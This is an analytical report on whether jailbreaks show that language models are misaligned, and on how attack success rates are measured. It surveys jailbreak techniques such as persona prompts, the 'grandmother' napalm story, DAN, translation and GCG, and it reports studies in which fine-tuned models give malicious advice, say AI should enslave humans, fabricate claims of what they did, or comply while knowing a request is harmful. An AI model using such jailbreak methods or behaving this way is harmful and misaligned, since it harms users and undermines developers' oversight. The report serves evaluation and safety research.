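LessWrong users had argued about the word three years earlier. In early 2023, one of them objected to people calling prompt injections "misalignment", though most of the examples were what this report calls jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb wanted the explanation and got it, so the objector called this misuse. We do not expect a kitchen knife to resist its owner's bad intentions, and con artists can trick even decent people into acting against their values. The objector also guessed that OpenAI did not much care whether determined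 users got forbidden text, as long as it rarely appeared in normal use.

Commenters replied that the model might be aligned with the user but was misaligned with the company that had trained it to refuse. One compared the user to a phone thief, arguing that a phone should stay locked even though the thief is now the person using it. Another pointed out that one could excuse any misbehaviour by guessing that OpenAI secretly wanted it.

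The commenters chose the right standard, because alignment is a match with what the developer intends. But if every unwanted output on any input counts as misalignment, every model that anyone can jailbreak is misaligned by definition, and calling it misaligned means only that its safeguards failed. A comment on *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post about searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, shows how easily a model would meet that definition. According to the commenter, someone who can freely set the numbers that represent a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output and succeed half the time. Ordinary users have less power because they can choose only words, but the commenter expects that enough searching would still work. Getting a model to recite chosen text with an optimised input does not show what the model is disposed to pursue.

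One of the 2023 commenters suggested considering how much effort a jailbreak takes. Nobody thinks of a grandmother as violent if she would have to be drugged before she hurt anyone, but a man who lashes out at mild insults is violent even if he is peaceful on most days. By this standard, a jailbreak that takes specialists several weeks provides little evidence about the model's character, and one that a user could find by accident provides more.

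### Fragile, fooled or in character

People who reject the charge of misalignment offer at least three other diagnoses.

One explanation is that the model is not robust. In a discussion of the post *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a commenter listed machine-learning systems that opponents can defeat, including programs that read handwritten digits and programs that play the board game Go better than any human but lose to certain simple strategies. Another replied that none of these was an example of misalignment, "except arguably prompt injection". A Go program that loses to one of these strategies is still playing to win. If jailbreaks are failures of this kind, they should cluster on inputs unlike the training examples and become rarer as training covers more of them. Strings that are meaningless to a human reader should also sometimes work, and they do. The model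 should behave normally when it is not under attack.

Another diagnosis is that the model means well and has been deceived. A comment below the LessWrong post describes a user who says that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with the recipe for napalm. If that were true, he would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort him. According to the commenter, the model's moral reasoning is sound, but it believes a story that hardly any person would believe: "It's still aligned, it's just been conned." The commenter counts such jailbreaks as evidence for alignment, since a moral excuse can only work on a model that has absorbed some morality. If this diagnosis is right, a story that would justify the answer if true should work better than one that would not, and the model should refuse again once the lie is exposed.

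Another participant objected that many jailbreaks do not make the model believe anything false. We would call a man unethical if someone talked him into a murder he knew was wrong. The forged reasoning Ye and colleagues used also counts against the deception diagnosis, since it worked about as well when its justification was absurd. The commenter who defended the diagnosis conceded that paraphrasing a carefully worded jailbreak usually weakens it. Paraphrasing should not have that effect if the jailbreak works only because the model believes its story.

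The remaining diagnosis is that the model has switched to another character. Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text by many kinds of speakers, and later training teaches it to play one of them by default, a helpful and harmless assistant. A comment below the same post argues that only a character can be aligned or misaligned, so asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, a DAN prompt makes the model play a character with no scruples, and the assistant keeps its values but is no longer the one answering. If so, a model's internal activity should move away from its usual assistant pattern during a successful attack, the amount of harm should depend on the new character, and pulling the activity back should restore the refusals.

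The post's author answered that a developer needs an assistant that is aligned and that stays in charge under realistic attack. The author thought jailbreaks are strong evidence that the assistant does not stay in charge, and weaker evidence that the assistant itself is flawed. That is fair, and a victim would not care which character had helped the attacker. But the answer gives up much of the original claim, because a developer who cannot keep the right character in charge has a problem of prevention, and the right character may still have exactly the values the developer wanted.

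### When nobody asks for harm

If a jailbreak exposes a wrong aim in the model, jailbroken models should also behave badly when the user wants nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws to the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans, which they called emergent misalignment.

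*Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs* compared models trained on insecure code with jailbroken models, which were made by further training rather than by prompting. According to the blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of the training examples for the jailbroken models were harmless and 2% showed the assistant complying with a harmful request. The models trained on insecure code refused harmful requests more often than the jailbroken ones did, but they behaved worse on the broader tests, which included lying about plain facts and behaving unethically to earn rewards in a game. This is the opposite of what we would expect if compliance with harmful requests were a symptom of bad aims.

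*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI. It defines misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and tests for it with 44 prompts, many of them as innocent as "hey I feel bored". One version of GPT-4o had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it resembled a permanently jailbroken model. Its misalignment score was 7%, and the misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, such as replies to a vulnerable user.

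Training GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject made it misaligned more broadly. Wang and colleagues wrote sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of the model on incorrect answers. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. A version without refusal training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one after the same training on bad advice, so in this experiment refusal training neither caused the misalignment nor prevented it.

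The result was different when the researchers rewarded models for bad advice instead of giving them examples to copy. The models without safety training then became substantially more misaligned than the others. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore be easier to corrupt later, even if it is not malicious now.

These experiments are evidence against the inner-misalignment reading of jailbreaks, but they do not rule it out. The tests were small (Betley and colleagues used 56 innocent questions), and a model with a hidden aim might answer all of them well. The researchers had also changed the jailbroken models' weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak lasts only as long as the conversation.

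Work by Wang and colleagues also complicates the idea that a model isn't misaligned if it has only switched character. They found an internal feature that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the misaligned copies. Some of the reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad advice mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including DAN. A misaligned model may thus be one whose default character has become a harmful one. If so, a jailbroken model can play the same kind of character, but does so only when prompted.

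### Knowing that a request is harmful

The case for inner misalignment depended on models that seem to know the rule and break it. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, measured the two things separately. They removed the refusals of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate harmful answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and another model rewarded the ones that broke the safety rules most seriously.
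- In abliteration, the researchers edited the weights to suppress the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues.

All three methods brought the models close to the maximum score of 5 for harmful compliance. The researchers then asked each model whether the same requests broke safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse them, and whether they sought usable harmful guidance. The models jailbroken by reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the original models. The fine-tuned models had largely lost this ability. Abliteration left it almost intact in Llama and weakened it in Qwen.

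So at least one kind of jailbroken model recognises harm and complies anyway. Kabir and Tiganj then began each harmful request with an instruction to reflect on safety standards. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers, where 1 is harmless.

| Model and method | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
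| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In Qwen, a reminder completely undid the effect of training that had rewarded harm, which would be odd if the model had adopted harm as its aim. It looks more as if the model still had the relevant knowledge but was no longer using it. The effect on fine-tuned models, which Kabir and Tiganj describe as negligible, was negligible only for Qwen. The fine-tuned Llama improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the Llama trained by reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning had also badly damaged Llama, cutting its score on school mathematics from 76.9% to 2.4%, so some of its lower harmfulness may be due to incoherence.

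Another result suggests that the reinforcement learning had mostly taught the models to say yes. They claimed to have done things they had no means of doing, and they made up facts about things that do not exist. On a test for made-up facts, Llama's error rate rose from 16% to 97%. Fifty more steps of training it to admit its limits cut the rate to 2% but left it almost as willing to help with harmful requests. A tendency to satisfy every request might explain why a model would invent facts about an imaginary animal, whereas an intent to cause harm would not.

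The study covers two small models, includes no repeat runs to show how much the results vary by chance, and uses only methods that change the weights. It is therefore only indirect evidence about a prompt typed into a commercial chatbot. But it does show that "the model knew it was wrong" can be true of a system whose bad behaviour came from ordinary training on 64 prompts.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that recognising harm and producing it are separate in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for these answers but not for ordinary tasks, which were only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The altered models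 gave far fewer harmful answers under attack, but could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers.

Orgad and colleagues identified a set of weights from malware requests alone, and altering those weights also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They found shared machinery for writing harmful answers, which a model could have without any inclination to use it. The finding therefore does not establish inner misalignment, though a supporter of that view might take it as a sign of something unified behind the answers. This machinery was separate from the model's other abilities mainly in models that had been through safety training, which suggests that the training helped to create the separation. The altered models also refused too much, including some harmless questions about money, so the weights were not involved only in harmful answers.

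### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the persona diagnosis's prediction about a model's internal activity. They had three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for the normal assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that measures how assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

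The researchers tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigned the model a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much rarer. The models usually still discussed the subject but turned to something harmless. In two of the models, the researchers also kept the activations from falling below a set level on this axis. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

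This is good evidence that a change of character makes many of these jailbreaks succeed. The change can also wear off quickly. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information, and it began answering unethical questions. A few ordinary requests to explain investment topics brought its activations back to the normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier questions. In many other conversations, the model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. A lasting change in the model's aims would not normally disappear after a few questions about investment.

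The persona diagnosis leaves much unexplained. About 40% of the harmful answers remained with the floor in place. When the researchers gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, its distance from the assistant persona correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52), so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character then affects how likely they are.

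In the broker conversation, Qwen was still willing to play the broker with the floor in place, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. If a model can keep a role while refusing such requests, its role and values can change separately, and a clean switch to another character is too simple an account of what went wrong.

Lu and colleagues tested only attacks that assign the model a character, so their results provide little evidence about encoded requests or machine-generated strings. None of the models they tested was among the most capable of its time, and none used extended reasoning. They conclude that training steers a model towards the assistant character but ties it there only loosely. A critic of the developers can accept this conclusion without believing that the assistant has bad aims.

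### How much one success should change an estimate

Even without settling on a diagnosis, one can ask how much a jailbreak should raise the probability that a model is misaligned. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the jailbreak = odds before × (probability of a jailbreak if the model is misaligned ÷ probability if it is aligned but fragile)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that skilled attackers would find a jailbreak with probability 0.99 if the model is misaligned and 0.95 if it is aligned but fragile. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04, so finding a jailbreak raises the odds of misalignment to about 0.26 and the probability to 20.7%. The jailbreak is weak evidence of misalignment because it was almost as likely if the model was aligned but fragile.

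These numbers are invented, but the second is hard to avoid while attackers succeed against nearly every model. If attackers broke only 20% of aligned models, the same success would raise the estimate from 20% to 55%. The strength of a jailbreak as evidence about one model's aims therefore depends on how robust other models are.

A long list of jailbreaks adds little evidence of misalignment either. Ten successes would raise the estimate to about 27% if each were independent evidence, but they are not independent, because once one trick has worked, the next success is even less surprising whether or not the model is misaligned.

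The details of an attack can be better evidence of misalignment than its success. Suppose that 30% of misaligned models, but only 10% of fragile ones, would say an act is wrong and then help with it anyway when jailbroken. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and observing this behavior raises the estimated probability that the model is misaligned from 20.7% to 44%. The argument on LessWrong relies on a difference of this sort.

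Work on separating recognition from behaviour gives reason to doubt that the difference is so large. Kabir and Tiganj produced models that condemned requests and still complied with them, simply by rewarding compliance, and a reminder was enough to stop one of them. If 25% of fragile models would condemn a request and still comply, the estimate rises only to 24%. The attack may also have produced the confession. A model prompted to play a remorseful villain will express remorse, and a model trained to add warnings may attach one to an answer it should not have given. A stated objection shows that the model can classify the request, but not that it complied because some motive outweighed the objection.

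Harm that nobody requested would be stronger evidence of misalignment than compliance with a harmful request. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing a rude limerick and it also urges him to stop seeing his friends, obedience does not easily explain the advice, because neither he nor the developer asked for it. But if the attacker had told the chatbot to play a manipulative villain, the advice might be part of the role, so one would have to know what the role called for. Bad behaviour that continued in a new conversation, with no trace of the attack prompt, would be harder to explain as obedience or role-play.

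The best way to check whether a prompt has exposed a suspected fault in a model is to run the same prompt on a comparable model without that fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on insecure code with a system prompt telling them to act as a malicious assistant. This was meant to make the models link the bad behaviour to that instruction and behave well without it, and on standard tests they mostly did. But prompts related to the training, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code, brought the misalignment back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

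If a prompt produced malicious answers from 40% of models with a fault and 1% of those without it, one such answer would raise the estimated probability that a model has the fault from 20% to 91%. Researchers who create the fault themselves can make this comparison because they still have the original model. Someone who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot usually has no version of it that is known to be aligned, and another company's model differs in too many other ways to be used for the comparison.

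## What does an attack success rate measure?

The usual measure in jailbreak research is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which a judge decides that an attack has worked. Researchers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, that a defence has helped, or that a new attack works better than an old one. The rate depends on the model, but also heavily on how the tester set up the test.

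### How the number is made

The tester chooses a set of harmful requests, an attack to apply to them, a number of tries, a rule for combining the tries into one result, and a judge.

For example, a tester might try to get dessert recipes from the supermarket's cooking assistant, which has a rule against desserts. She writes 50 requests, turns each into a scene from a play and submits each scene ten times. She gets recipes in 50 of the 500 answers, and all 50 come from just 12 of the requests. She could report a success rate of 10%, counting answers, or 24%, counting requests that worked at least once.

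Her other choices also affect the rate. Adding ten requests for banana bread, which the supermarket had no real objection to, would probably have raised it. If she had also tried a letter to a grandmother and counted a request as successful when either disguise worked, the rate could not have fallen. And a judge who counted every reply without an apology as a success would have included those where the assistant changed the subject.

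Researchers do not agree on names for these options. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, while another used it for the success rate of the single best attack. If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 33%. Studies also differ on whether the attacker may tune an attack on the requests used to score it, and on whether one prompt must work for every request.

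### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to generalize to patients outside the trial and accept three-year survival as a good measure of "better". Nobody would accept the comparison if the 65% were survival after two years and the 40% survival after three. They argue that jailbreak researchers often make this kind of mismatched comparison.

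They set two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of requests the test is meant to represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. The success rate then estimates the probability that such an attacker succeeds on a request from that range. Even a perfectly accurate measurement can be irrelevant to safety, as it would be if a tester defined an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

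Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack that varies the settings for how a model picks its words. On a version of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported success on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, the automated string search published in July 2023. They generated one answer per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack (eight under each of 49 settings), then had a program choose the most promising of the 392 to pass to the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. So we can't tell from these two success rates which attack is better.

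### What repetition does

If request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ on each independent try, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in *K* tries is the average, over all the requests, of

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*K*

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries at every request has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Suppose instead that the attack never works on half of the requests and works on 2% of tries at the other half. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries at each request, the attack would be expected to have succeeded on only 43% of them (0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100)). After 1,000 tries at each, it would have succeeded on nearly every request in the first case, but no number of tries would raise the share above half in the second.

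Repetition can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak but only one attempt at the undisguised request. For the smallest Llama 2 model, they reported success rates of 31% for the undisguised requests and 88% for the best jailbreak, with most of the other jailbreaks below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave that model the same 160 requests undisguised, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

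In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues showed that two attacks can swap rank when the number of tries changes. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests. On one model, Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request. An attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches and could draw up to 25 answers. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers per request, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%.

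They had also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the smaller number of answers may not explain the whole fall. They ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance. With 50 requests, a rate of 32% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but the swing here is much larger. I conclude only that the rewording attack did better with its original budget and the fiction attack did better when each had five answers, which doesn't show that either attack is stronger in general.

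Even attacks that use the same number of answers can require different amounts of work. In this study GCG needed only one final answer per request, but it first ran 250 rounds of search with up to 512 candidate strings in each. The search requires access to a model's weights, so an attacker who has only a chat window cannot run it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets and testing the undisguised request with the same number of tries as the attack.

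### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues based their 160 requests on the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 forbidden categories. Even without a jailbreak, each model answered between 31% and 52% of the requests overall, and in some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They also compared the ten requests about political activity with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, and a model can truthfully answer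 yes without producing any.

Chu and colleagues highlighted a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activity. That figure may mostly measure how willing the models were to answer acceptable or doubtful questions. In the sample Llama 3 answers that the Microsoft researchers reviewed, the model refused the one clearly forbidden request. A test like this also rewards the wrong behaviour, because a model that refused to discuss dating apps at all would look safer.

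The choice of requests also makes it hard to compare categories. If a model answers 60% of the fraud requests and 20% of the weapons requests, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud requests may be easier. Researchers have no standard way to match difficulty across categories. The comparison still makes sense if both sets are samples of what real users ask, because the rates then estimate how often the model complies with each kind of request in practice.

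### What the judge adds

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The first counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock phrases of refusal. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases according to the phrase list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first with the phrase list and the classifier, and last with the language model.

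The large gap is understandable, since many of the "successful" answers only translated the request back into English. But differences in strictness don't fully explain why the judges disagree. The classifier scored the fiction attack at 0%, while the language model scored it at 37.3%.

Nobody had checked this language model's verdicts against those of people, and the model had also helped to create two of the attacks. It wrote the prompts for an attack based on persuasion, which had the highest success rate, 52.7%, when the same model judged the answers, but only 6.7% when the classifier did. The model may have been biased towards its own prompts, though it had also guided PAIR, which it rated at only about 21%. In the test of repeated plain requests to Llama 2, the language model counted half of the requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the phrase list all of them. In a small, informal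 check by hand, one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%, which was closest to the language model's.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers, one of 400 and one of 330. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for the five judges that need one, so that differences between them would come from the method of judging. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each, did best on both sets. It agreed with the human verdict on 92.3% of the 400 answers and 95.2% of the 330. Its false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it counted as successes, was 5.8% on the larger set and 3.9% on the smaller. StrongREJECT's judge came second on both.

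A judge can agree with people on most answers, and produce a nearly correct success rate, yet often be wrong about which attacks succeeded. People had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successes, so a judge that called everything a failure would have agreed with them 78% of the time. The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench agreed on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as successes were real ones. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, of which about 55 were real, and missed about 18. The false alarms and misses largely cancelled out, so its overall success rate would have been about 26%, not far from the true 22%, even though it was wrong about 48 answers.

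As Mu points out, each set of answers came from researchers who had built one of the six judges, and the data may reflect their own idea of success. JADES's makers created the larger set, but JADES also did best on the smaller set, which came from the makers of a rival judge, so its makers' influence on the data is unlikely to explain the result. The human labels were also imperfect, and all the answers were in English.

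### When most attacks fail

Small errors by a judge matter most when a model is hard to jailbreak. Let *a* be the true success rate. The rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of successes caught × *a*) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*))

Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 answers, it would catch 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 failures. The measured rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 67 flagged answers, about 27%, would be real successes.

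These error rates are not pessimistic. On the smaller set in Mu's test, JADES caught about 92% of the successes and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures. At those rates, a model with a true success rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 5.7%, and about a third of the flagged answers would be real successes. The result might be better in practice, because the smaller set contained no refusals. Attacks on a well-defended model mostly fail because it refuses flatly, and a judge should seldom mistake a flat refusal for help.

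If half of the attacks succeeded, the judge in the example would report a success rate of 47.5%, and about 95% of the answers it flagged would be real successes. So a judge that was good enough for the chatbots of 2023 may not be good enough for a model that resists nearly every attack. Such a judge will also hide improvement. If the developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

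A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

*a* = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged)

In the example, this correction recovers the true 2%. But when the success rate is low, a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures but the tester thinks it flags 4%, she will get 3.1%. If she thinks it flags 6%, she will get 0.8%. It may be easier to have people read the 67 flagged answers, which would remove the false alarms but would not find the successes that the judge missed.

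Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case where a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. The two judges therefore ranked the models' safety against this attack in opposite order.

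Nguyen and colleagues show that repeated tries make a judge's false alarms a bigger problem. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and grades 50 answers to each request, will count about 39.5% of the requests as successes even if no attack works. A tester therefore has to check the judge on the full procedure, including the repeated tries, as well as on single answers.

### One message or a conversation

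Most well-known safety benchmarks score a model's reply to a single message, although a real attacker can keep trying after a refusal. In May 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco, using both single messages and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt over a conversation (*Proprietary Problems*, 2026). They sent each model 2,006 single messages and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows eight of the models.

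| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

The results for the Amazon models are a reason to be careful about comparing the two columns. Against Nova Lite, 63.6% of single messages succeeded, but only 28.9% of multi-turn attacks did. Extra turns cannot make an attacker's task harder, because he can always stop after one message, so the two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in the requests, the opening messages or what counted as an attempt. The requests probably did differ, because Conley and Chang sort the single messages under headings such as profanity and specialised advice,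 and the multi-turn attacks under headings such as murder and bomb threats. The ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 therefore combines the effect of a longer conversation with the effects of whatever else changed between the tests.

Comparisons within one column are sounder, because every model faced the same test. GPT-5.4 did about as well on single messages as Anthropic's models, which ranged from 2.2% to 3.6%, but clearly worse than all of them on multi-turn attacks, where they ranged from 11.2% to 16.2%. The two Grok rows describe the same model with reasoning off and on, and turning it on roughly halved the multi-turn rate.

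Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly because they were known to work well, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in the real world. They used the success verdicts in Cisco's existing data without rejudging the answers, and they do not report the judge's error rates. They also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product.

That last limit matters because Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. Cisco argues in its blog post on the study that if no model is safe by itself, companies need protection outside the model, and adds that the findings are meant to inform products like its own AI Defense. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". This is plausible, but the study did not test any guardrails, so it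 does not show how much they help. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements, though it does not make them wrong, and Cisco's report is fairly open about their limits.

An average over many attacks can also hide where the successes come from. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get a payment agent to make unauthorized transfers. Over six kinds of attack, the agent made 10 in about 36,600 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts, a roughly fourteenfold difference in rate. But 112 of the 130 came from one technique, which used forged receipts. Without that technique, there were only 27 successes in total, and the multi-turn rate was about twice the single-turn rate. A developer who saw only the fourteenfold figure might spend months working on long conversations in general, when most of the successes came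 from forged receipts.

The rate also depends on the attacker's limits. In *ADVERSA* (2026), one language model attacked others over several rounds but sometimes refused to write the attack. Three of the turns aimed at Gemini 3.1 Pro were lost this way, so part of Gemini's apparent resistance came from the attacker's refusals. The attacker succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, but a difference of one conversation is too small to rank the two models.

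### What a well-made rate supports

A well-measured attack success rate estimates how often one class of attacker, with a set limit on effort, succeeds against one deployed system. For instance, a tester might report that in May, with all its classifiers on, a company's assistant gave correct and usable answers to 12 of 200 harmful requests. The tester sampled the requests from those that real users had tried to get answered. The attackers were experienced but had no access to the weights, and they could make up to 100 tries at each request. Experts read every answer that the automated judge had flagged, and a random sample of the rest to see what it had missed.

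A critic could fairly cite this 6% as evidence that the company does not fully control its assistant when such attackers target it. It is much weaker evidence about a team with six months and its own search software, or about the next version of the assistant, and it does not explain why the 12 requests got through. To compare the assistant with a competitor's, the tester would have to use the same requests, attackers and budget, and check the judge separately on each company's answers. If she also reported the rate after one try and after ten, readers could see how much it depended on repeated attempts.

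An attack success rate is often unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to testers who only want to find examples of bad behaviour, since one confirmed example is enough to show that the safeguards failed on that input.

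## What does it show when attacks fail?

No number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard will hold, but many failures can be good evidence that it will if the attackers tried the right things. In July 2026, two commercial models withstood 1,500 attacks each, while hundreds succeeded against two competing models.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran this test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some put the forbidden request inside a story or a document, and others add a persona, a disguise or a fixed follow-up message. A program combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. The researchers ran all 1,500 through the developers' own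 paid services, so they tested deployed systems rather than the models alone.

The 360 forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that stage were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

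| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The totals are 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini. The number of separate weaknesses is smaller, because the expert kept reusing a small set of techniques that worked.

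The costs for Grok and Gemini are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A second calculation, which adjusts for near-duplicates, estimates the cost for an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply and stops at the first success. Outside biology, it gives $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Both calculations assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

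FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It claims that an attack developed for $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks had included ten such jailbreaks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so the developer had apparently strengthened Grok's defenses in biology while leaving the other four domains about as weak as before or weaker.

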